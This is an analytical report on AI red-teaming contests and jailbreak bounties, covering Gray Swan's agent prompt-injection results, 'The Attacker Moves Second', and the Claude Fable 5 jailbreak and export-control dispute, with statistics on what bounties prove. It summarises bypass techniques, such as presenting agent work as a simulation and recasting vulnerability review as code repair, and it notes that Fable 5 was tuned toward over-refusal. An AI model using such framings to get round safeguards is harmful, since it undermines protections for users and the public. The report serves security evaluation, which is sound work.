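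For a later experiment Gray Swan kept a sample of successful attacks, with at most nine for each scenario on each model. The size of each sample gives a rough idea of how widely a model failed:

| Model | Successful attacks kept |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 | 109 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 |
| GPT-5 | 163 |
| Grok 4 | 182 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 211 |
| SecAlign 70B | 217 |
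| DeepSeek V3.1 | 253 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 272 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 |
| Nova 1 Premier | 315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |

Kimi, SecAlign and DeepSeek look better here than they should, because they could not read images and were not tested on the eight computer-use scenarios. GPT-5.1 was added only for the second main wave. Meta's SecAlign ranks surprisingly low in the table, given that its developers had trained it specifically to resist prompt injection.

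This was a fairly good comparison. Gray Swan gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so nobody could easily target a particular company, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. But Kimi, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 could reason before answering, while the other models had reasoning turned off. The researchers later found that reasoning made Kimi more robust, which suggests that some of the other models might have done better with it on. Gemini's poor result was also due in large part to the computer-use scenarios, where attacks succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time. Without them it would still have come last, but by much less.

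The requirement of concealment widened the gap between the best and worst models. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53 per cent of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5 per cent. Opus had an overall rate of 0.5 per cent and passed the second judge in 23.7 per cent of cases, so it must have carried out the action in about 2 per cent of attempts. On actions alone, Gemini was roughly eight times as vulnerable as Opus, compared with 17 times in the published ranking. The smaller ratio is more relevant to a user whose files an agent has deleted, because that user will care about the deletion at least as much as the cover-up.

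CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses the sharp differences between models and suggests that contests like this can help users choose one. This seems right, provided that users check the results for the kind of work they have in mind. On average, attacks succeeded 4.82 per cent of the time against agents that used tools, 3.13 per cent in computer use and 2.51 per cent in coding. Opus was an exception, as attacks on it succeeded more often in computer use (1.1 per cent) than with tools (0.6 per cent).

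### What transfer and repetition do to the count

Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 attacks in their sample on all 13 models and two others. Those that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Dziemian (2026) concluded in a summary for Gray Swan, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that someone who can break the most robust model can probably break them all.

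The researchers think that attacks on robust models exploit deeper weaknesses in how language models follow instructions. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The attacks on Opus came only from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat it, and these were probably easier than average. An attack written for an easy scenario tends to work on many models, whichever model it came from. A fairer test would compare these attacks with attacks on weaker models in the same scenarios. Participants could also reuse an attack from one model on another during the contest, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their transfer figures.

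The reruns included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Sixteen per cent of the attacks succeeded against it, compared with 45 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model is probably more resistant, but none of the attacks had been designed against it.

The number of successes is also a poor measure of the number of different weaknesses. Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so changing a single character made a new attack. The researchers found 63 nearly identical successes from one participant, all built on a template that presented the agent's work as a simulation. Together they beat nine models and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research that shows the practical danger for developers. In that research, training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a larger collection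 could simply repeat the same attack many times.

Some of the successful attacks were also unreliable. The judges saw only one run of each attack, because running hundreds of thousands of attacks several times would have cost too much. When the researchers reran the sampled attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had first beaten, at least half worked again, but many did not.

### An event with eleven challenges

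A contest can compare levels of difficulty instead of models. In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity exercises, held a ten-day event in which players had to trick chatbots built for the purpose. Players had to get some chatbots to reveal a secret or restricted data, and others to make a wrong decision, such as giving a support ticket too high a priority. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the logs.

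The researchers counted 217 of the 504 people who registered as active. Players could try the 11 challenges in any order, unlike the levels of Anthropic's demo. The easiest challenge had 213 solvers (about 98% of active players), and the next three had 182 each. The number of solvers then declined gradually to 133 for the tenth challenge, before dropping to 74 (about 34%) for the last, which combined several defences.

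The 98 per cent is high largely because the researchers counted players as active only if they had solved at least one challenge. Anthropic counted the 339 participants in its demo in a similar way. Of everyone who registered, 42 per cent solved the easiest challenge. The rate among people who made a serious attempt is somewhere between the two, but we can't narrow it further from the published figures.

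People who did not solve the later challenges may have failed them or never tried them. Players losing interest could produce the same fall in solvers even if the challenges did not get harder. Suppose everyone who tries any of the 11 challenges solves it, but a tenth of the remaining players lose interest after each one. Then 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, would solve the last, and a graph of solvers at each level would look as if the challenges had become much harder.

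Bozdemir and colleagues recorded who opened the last challenge, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Group | Players | Share that solved the last challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 504 | 15% |
| Active | 217 | 34% |
| Opened the last challenge | 170 | 44% |
| Solved all ten others | 123 | 59% |

The organisers logged attempts as well as solutions, so players who tried and failed can be separated from those who never tried. Of the 143 active players who did not solve the challenge, 96 had tried and 47 had not. The 47 would probably have made little difference if they had tried. All of them had solved fewer than ten challenges, and only one of the 46 players in that range who did try succeeded. At that success rate, the 47 would have raised the number of solvers from 74 to 75. Most of the fall among active players therefore seems to reflect real difficulty.

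Difficulty also depends on who is trying. Almost everyone who had struggled earlier failed the last challenge, but most of those who had solved all the others solved it too. The 34 per cent figure therefore averages two very different groups, and it would have been much higher or lower with a different mix of players.

The organisers rated the last challenge as only medium and the other ten as easy. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that layered defences still frustrate skilled attackers, but one challenge that 72 of the 123 strongest players solved is limited evidence for that. Some teams solved it without a feature that the organisers had expected them to need. The researchers accepted these solutions because they were grading the outcome, and they note that such shortcuts are hard to prevent when the target is a language model.

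They also report that players did better at making chatbots misjudge something than at extracting data, with average solve rates of 82.5 and 74.6 per cent. Only two challenges were of the first kind, and the other nine included the last challenge. The researchers' own counts of solvers give an average of about 72 per cent for data extraction, or 77 per cent without the last challenge. The remaining difference is too small to show that one kind of attack is generally easier.

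### People against automated attacks

The Arena's rules in 2025 did not allow automated tools. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, compared such tools directly with people. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attack succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

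The work included an online contest with more than 500 participants, ten models and five of the defences. The top seven people shared $14,600, including $8,000 for the winner. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful prompt, and a participant lost that prize if somebody found a shorter one.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. The search used a language model to write variations on its most promising attacks and could query the target up to 800 times.

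| Attacker | Scenarios beaten |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

The first figure counts a scenario as beaten if anyone succeeded, and up to about 500 people could try each one. The search had only one run per scenario, and the researchers think more runs would have helped it considerably. Comparing the search with individual participants is fairer. The best participant beat about two more scenarios than the search, which did better than the other two people who had tried all 29. Participants also chose how much effort to put into each scenario, while the search had the same limit on all of them. The result is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but it only weakly supports the claim that a skilled individual was better than the search.

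The problem with o3 also appeared in the contest's tests of defences. The researchers tested each defence in a pair of challenges, one with the defence and one without, and several models appeared easier to attack when defended. With one filter, 23.8 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3 per cent without it. A filter that blocks attacks should not make a model easier to hijack. Participants did not know that a defence might be present, and many may have solved the undefended version first and reused their best prompts on the defended one. Different people may also have attempted the two versions. A success rate from an open contest depends on who tried and what they already knew, so it can mislead even when the model and task are the same.

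This comparison is also quickly becoming outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced a model trained specifically to attack other models. OpenAI thought existing red-teaming methods could not keep up, so it developed this model, which it describes as a strong red teamer. An automated attacker from late 2026 would probably do considerably better than the 2025 search did, so humans may no longer have their narrow lead in those 29 scenarios.

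### The Arena's relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, about how the work had changed.

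When the Arena opened in September 2024, its targets were chatbots. Fredrikson said participants jailbroke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes, and skilled participants could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge, and Fredrikson said the pool of people able and willing to do it had shrunk. The Arena's online community still had about 15,000 members, but keeping them interested had taken a lot of work. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to attract new people.

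A smaller pool of capable attackers would make results harder to compare over time. If the success rate falls from one contest to the next, the models may have improved, or the best attackers may have stopped taking part. Gray Swan could check this by including an unchanged older model in each new contest. A sharp drop in successes against that model would suggest the attackers had become weaker.

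The level of protection may differ too. Fredrikson told Kahn that every model on the public Arena has guardrails, and that Gray Swan keeps models without them for private contests with vetted participants. For the results published in March, Gray Swan had asked developers to turn off separate classifiers and filters. If "guardrails" includes these, the new results will not be directly comparable. Gray Swan does not appear to have published results from the new contest as of early December 2026.

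## The Claude Fable 5 bounty and the dispute after launch

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that an external bounty had found no universal jailbreak. Within days a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken the model, and on 12 June the US government restricted access to it because of another reported jailbreak. Neither claim contradicts the bounty's result, which was only that participants had not found a universal jailbreak.

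### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because the model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Everyone could use Fable 5, which has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

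This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, by Anthropic's early count. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set Fable 5 to block many more harmless requests than any model it had launched before. Some of the robustness therefore came from over-refusal, as with the 2024 prototype.

The bounty involved over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic mentions it when discussing the cybersecurity classifiers, so participants were probably trying to get help with cyberattacks. The launch post does not give the number of participants or attempts, the tasks, or the rewards, so it is hard to know how much the 1,000 hours of testing proves.

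The same post describes several other tests. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests in single messages, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Red-teaming organisations tried longer agentic tasks and found no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round. Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could restart or rewind when the classifiers blocked it. The company says it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker succeeded at some of the simple ones.

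The institute's progress matters most, because it had found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's cyber safeguards within hours and so might well have found one here with more time. On 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This time it cited thousands of hours of testing by all its testers combined, but it didn't mention the institute's progress.

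That statement defines a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Unlike the standard in Anthropic's biology bounties, this definition has no threshold, so Anthropic has to judge whether a jailbreak is broad enough to qualify.

Anthropic also expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not show that any one attack works widely, or that somebody can find it in a reasonable time, which is what a bounty tests.

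### From launch to redeployment

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Within days | Pliny the Liberator claims a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
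| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

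The letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in any detail. CyberScoop reported that officials thought foreign adversaries could jailbreak the model if researchers in the United States could. CNAS adds that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

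Accounts differ on which jailbreak alarmed the government. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, says it was Pliny's jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the controls to a report by researchers at Amazon, and CyberScoop mentions both Amazon's report and one from another researcher. Amazon's report was probably the main cause, since Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing it with the government and Amazon.

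### Pliny's published outputs

Pliny, who had complained about the grading in the 2025 demo, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5 with prompting methods that involved several AI agents. The post included screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny also released what appeared to be the model's system prompt, which matters little because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

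An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the company's safety systems. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, but the classifiers are separate from the model and keep working when it complies. The spokesperson also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use had found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

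The point about authorship is plausible, since someone who triggers a classifier still gets an answer from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and could mistake it for Fable 5's. But only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders have to take its word for this.

Anthropic went too far in denying that there was any jailbreak. On 30 June it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and listed the model's training to refuse dangerous requests among those safeguards. By that definition, anyone who persuades Fable 5 to help with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse has a jailbreak, even if it is minor and the classifiers would contain it.

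Pliny's outputs don't contradict the bounty's result under either the definition in the June statement or the one from Anthropic's earlier bounties, because a few screenshots from four subjects can't show that one strategy works reliably across a whole domain. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless treated it as settled that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

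### The report behind the export controls

Anthropic had privately asked Katie Moussouris to assess the Amazon report. Moussouris founded the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and she described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

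The researchers had collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and written new code with deliberate ones. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked it to do that instead. They then turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

Anthropic's summary sounds more serious. Anthropic said the method got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two accounts probably describe the same output, because a script that tests a fix usually has to try the attack the fix should stop.

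Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Fortune (2026) reported that she had found the jailbreak easy, but her own post denies that it was a jailbreak. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls, according to Techzine.

She is right about the value of the work, but Fable 5 refused it under one description and did it under another, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic is closer to the facts in calling the finding a minor jailbreak, meaning one that only gets through requests in the "safety margin". These requests are probably harmless, but the classifiers block them on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

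Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models to find out whether the outputs gave attackers anything new. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique. The vulnerabilities were easy enough for other models to find, so the results don't show whether the technique would also get Fable 5 to expose a difficult flaw that only a model of its class could find. Such help would be valuable to an attacker, and Anthropic says it wants to block it. A better test would use code with hard, unpublished flaws, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes such a test.

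Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. About two weeks later Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique in the report in over 99 per cent of cases, so the prediction about a fix was too pessimistic. Moussouris was right about the drawback for defenders, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for variations on the technique.

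According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99 per cent figure, but that claim is not in Anthropic's post.

The Amazon report concerned one kind of task, so it doesn't contradict "no universal jailbreak found" under any of Anthropic's definitions. The government seems to have applied a different standard, under which a narrow jailbreak was enough. Anthropic replied, plausibly, that this standard would stop almost every new model from launching. But officials may have known more than the public does. CNAS refers to jailbreaks by researchers at several companies besides Amazon, and two weeks after the controls began, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

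### 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks

0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and other flaws in AI systems, and sells a scanner that tests models against its collection. The company runs every jailbreak in the collection against each new model on release. Hall, writing for 0DIN, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

Hall calls the 11 a minimum, because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing. Some of the apparent improvement over Opus 4.8, from 91 to 11, may therefore reflect less testing. The collection may also have grown between releases, and Hall does not give its size. 0DIN has a commercial interest in saying both that Anthropic's models are getting harder to break and that customers still need a scanner.

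A separate page, 0DIN's *claude-fable-5*, lists three scans totalling 5,049 probes, of which 33 (0.65 per cent) succeeded. The company rates the model as low risk. The successes average 11 per scan, which may be where the headline number comes from.

The eleven jailbreaks show that an attacker with a good collection could have got something past at least one of Fable 5's safeguards on the first day. Hall does not claim that any of them works across a whole domain, as a universal jailbreak would. Hall also doesn't say what answers they produced or how detailed these were, so it isn't clear whether any would have earned money in Anthropic's bounty. The jailbreaks don't necessarily conflict with the outside partner's test, in which 30 public techniques failed. That test covered only single-message cyber requests, while 0DIN's successes may have involved other subjects, longer conversations or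 techniques it had not published.

### A scale for severity

During the dispute, nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic calls it the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
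|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
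| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five bands: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each band is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

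Anthropic's examples include a CJS-4 rating for a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks and a CJS-0 rating for a standard database attack found in common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Assessors may raise the calculated band if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because one output is severe enough on its own, because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others.

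Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find it, and scores the jailbreak at different points in time.

By assumption, no other tool or model could find the flaw in December 2021. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something new and very valuable, so it gets a high score for capability gain. If it worked only on this vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. The floor rule helps in that case because Anthropic's first reason for raising a band is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique that found it is narrow.

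Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so attackers no longer need the model to find it. The same jailbreak, with the same output, now has a capability gain of zero and is rated CJS-0, even though the model has not changed.

This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but oddly, it means that a jailbreak's severity can fall without the company fixing it, because other models catch up, including models with weak safeguards.

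The scale also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, the jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, even though it took only an ordinary request. An assessor who looks only at the outputs in a report could score a jailbreak too low, because responsible researchers often demonstrate a technique on known flaws. Scoring the technique fairly would require testing it on harder targets.

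Universality matters less on the CJS scale than in the bounties. It is one of four axes, and the top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that help experts, so the scale can give weight to narrow jailbreaks that mostly don't count under the universal standard.

Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but argues that they leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, has a similar weakness, and the US government has stopped using it as the main basis for deciding what federal agencies must fix.

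Resilient Cyber would also prefer an independent body to own the standard, because the companies drafting it make the models it will be used to assess. It suggests OWASP, a security organisation that is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The blog's author is a founding member of that project, but the concern about ownership is still reasonable, particularly because the most important axis depends on comparisons with other models, and the developer may run those comparisons itself.

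### The cyber programme and later claims

When Anthropic announced the redeployment, it opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers could report potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, including findings like Amazon's. Anthropic mentioned no reward in either of its two announcements. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it would start work on preliminary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

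On 4 July, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed what it called online rumours that a security researcher, Vitto Rivabella, had jailbroken the redeployed model. These rumours are not enough to judge whether the jailbreak was real, let alone universal.

Pliny also claimed in July to have a universal technique but withheld it. If the claim is true, it would be the first in this dispute to involve a universal jailbreak, which the bounty had failed to find. It would not contradict Anthropic's earlier statements, because the company had said only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June and that researchers were still looking.

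Withholding a working technique keeps it from attackers, but it also prevents others from checking how many tasks it works on. Pliny could settle much of that question without publishing the method by letting a trusted third party choose the tasks and watch the results. Until something like that happens, the claim is weak evidence, although Pliny's record makes it more credible than an anonymous claim.

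*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The researchers ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. This design is good for comparing models on the same requests, but it does not directly test for a universal jailbreak, because different attacks can succeed on different requests.

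The latest complaint is about how Anthropic handles reports. On 5 December iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's claim that several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots still work and that the company does not answer emails about them. According to the article, the researcher described these methods in July with collaborators from the CERT division of the Software Engineering Institute. This is only the researcher's account, and Anthropic may have read the emails and judged the findings too minor to fix. But a reporting programme is of limited use if researchers can't find out whether anyone read their reports or why the problems remain unfixed.

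Anthropic's current version is Claude Fable 5.2, so anyone reviving a claim from the summer would first have to show that the technique still works on the newer model.

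## How hours, attempts and participants relate to success

Anthropic has given hours for three bounties in which nobody found a universal jailbreak: an estimated 4,720 for the first bounty, 1,736 for the campaign on the probe system, and just over 1,000 for the Claude Fable 5 bounty. A long search that finds nothing is better evidence than a short one, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how much better.

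### A constant rate of findings

Suppose participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour of work. In T hours they would find rT on average, and the chance that they find none is e^(−rT).

The chance that a test finds nothing falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. If a test finds nothing, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate r is therefore about 3/T. A higher rate is hard to believe, because a defence that weak would survive the test less than one time in 20.

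None of the companies appears to have published bounds like these. These bounds and the other probabilities, p-values and worked examples that follow were calculated for this report from the published totals, except where a source is named.

| Bounty with no universal jailbreak | Hours | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of finding none at the public demo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First invited bounty | 4,720 | One per 1,570 hours | 28% |
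| Probe system | 1,736 | One per 580 hours | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,000 | One per 330 hours | 76% |

The last column uses the one universal jailbreak that entrants found in about 3,700 hours of Anthropic's public demo. If the probe system had been as easy to break as the demo, its bounty would still have had about a five-in-eight chance of finding no universal jailbreak. A perfect defence would have made that result only 1.6 times as likely. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore very weak evidence that the probe system is harder to break than the demo was.

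The demo's rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single finding. Its 95 per cent interval runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000. The 3,700 hours exclude time spent by participants who failed the first level. If the rate is calculated from the full 10,000 hours, the chance of finding nothing rises to 84 per cent for a test as long as the probe system's and 90 per cent for one as long as Fable 5's.

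The first bounty gives the tightest bound on the success rate, but it tested a prototype that refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. The number of hours spent is also an estimate, and across Sharma and colleagues' interval for it, the bound ranges from one success per 1,080 hours to one per 2,480. If the report that succeeded through a deployment error had counted, the bound would be about one per 1,000.

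A bounty would need about 11,100 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak at the demo's rate. This would cost roughly $220,000 at the first bounty's average of $20 an hour, which is not much for a company of Anthropic's size.

### Attempts instead of hours

The same model works for attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to criticise the attack success rate, the usual score for comparing jailbreak methods. Many papers count a request as broken if any attempt on it works. An attack that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts would then score 1 per cent with one attempt per request and about 60 per cent with 90, without being any better.

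The researchers tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that hides it in layers of fiction by 32 percentage points. But the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, and the other was allowed only one. When they allowed each attack five responses, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

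The choice of judge mattered even more. Translating requests into less common languages worked 96 per cent of the time according to a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7 per cent according to one that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed were only translations of the request back into English.

In another experiment, they sent each request 100 times to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. By the stricter judge's standard, the model gave at least one harmful answer to half the requests. These models are old and weakly defended, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the problem with counting attempts applies to any model whose answers vary between runs.

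Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every attack the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. OpenAI does something similar in its tests of GPT-6 Astra with adaptive attackers, plotting the pass rate against the number of attempts, n. The model passes at n only if it withstands all n attempts. This plot is much more informative than a single percentage, though the tests cover the model without the classifiers that protect it in use.

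Retries also weaken an argument that OpenAI makes for concentrating on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. That is true if one failure ruins the whole attack, but if the attacker can retry a failed turn, the effort rises only in proportion to the number of turns. With 100 turns and an even chance of success on each, an attacker who can retry needs about 200 attempts on average. An attacker who had to start over after every failure would need around 10^30 attempts at single turns. In practice, the effort depends largely on whether the company bans the attacker before they have made enough retries to succeed.

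The estimated chance of finding no universal jailbreak can also depend on whether effort is measured in attempts or hours. The demo produced one universal jailbreak in about 300,000 chats. At that rate, a campaign with the probe system's 198,000 attempts would find none 52 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when the rate is based on hours. Neither unit is clearly right, because participants in the two events worked at different speeds and may have used scripts to different extents.

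### Whether the newer defences did better

Cunningham and colleagues rank four defences by high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. They don't give intervals for these rates, which the constant-rate model can supply:

| Defence | Found per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Split classifiers | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Cascade | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
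| Probe system | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The intervals overlap substantially. At the split classifiers' rate, participants would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in the probe system, but they found one.

We can test whether chance could explain this by using the 14 vulnerabilities that participants found in the two systems, one of which was in the probe system. The probe system received 22 per cent of the combined attempts, so if the systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have a 22 per cent chance of being in it. The chance that none of the 14 would be is 3 per cent, and the chance that exactly one would be is 12 per cent. The one-sided p-value, the chance on that assumption of a result at least this favourable to the probe system, is therefore about 0.15, above the 0.05 that researchers usually require.

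| Comparison | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Exchange classifier against split classifiers (same rules) | 0.25 |
| Probe system against cascade (same rules) | 0.51 |
| Cascade against split classifiers | 0.11 |
| Probe system against split classifiers | 0.15 |
| All three newer defences against split classifiers | 0.045 |

The two comparisons under the same rules are the fairest but also the least conclusive. There is almost no evidence that the probe system is harder to break than the cascade. Pooling the three newer defences gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000, which is modest evidence that Anthropic's redesigns helped. However, the pooled campaigns had different questions and rewards, and the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves some suspicion.

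If the observed discovery rates are accurate, about 600,000 attempts on the probe system, three times as many as it received, would have given a roughly 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from the split classifiers. Distinguishing it from the cascade with the same probability would take around six million attempts on each system. All four campaigns together had 1.7 million attempts, so counting discoveries in a bounty of the present size cannot distinguish between two good defences.

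The p-values are probably also too low, because they are calculated as if each vulnerability were an independent event. One person may have found several with variations on the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many people found the 13 vulnerabilities. If four people found them all, the effective number of independent events would be much closer to four than to 13.

### Learning

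All four complete passes came on the sixth and seventh days of the week-long demo. If the success rate had been constant and entrants had worked equally hard every day, the chance of this would be two-sevenths to the fourth power, or 0.7 per cent. If nobody had worked seriously until Anthropic offered prizes on the third day, the chance would still be only 2.6 per cent.

The obvious explanation is that a universal jailbreak takes a series of discoveries. The four successful entrants had spent 50 hours each on average, and none had spent less than 33. Compare a task that an attacker solves in one lucky step, after 50 hours on average, with a task of eight steps that take 6.25 hours each on average:

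| Hours one person has worked | Chance of success, one step | Chance of success, eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.03% |
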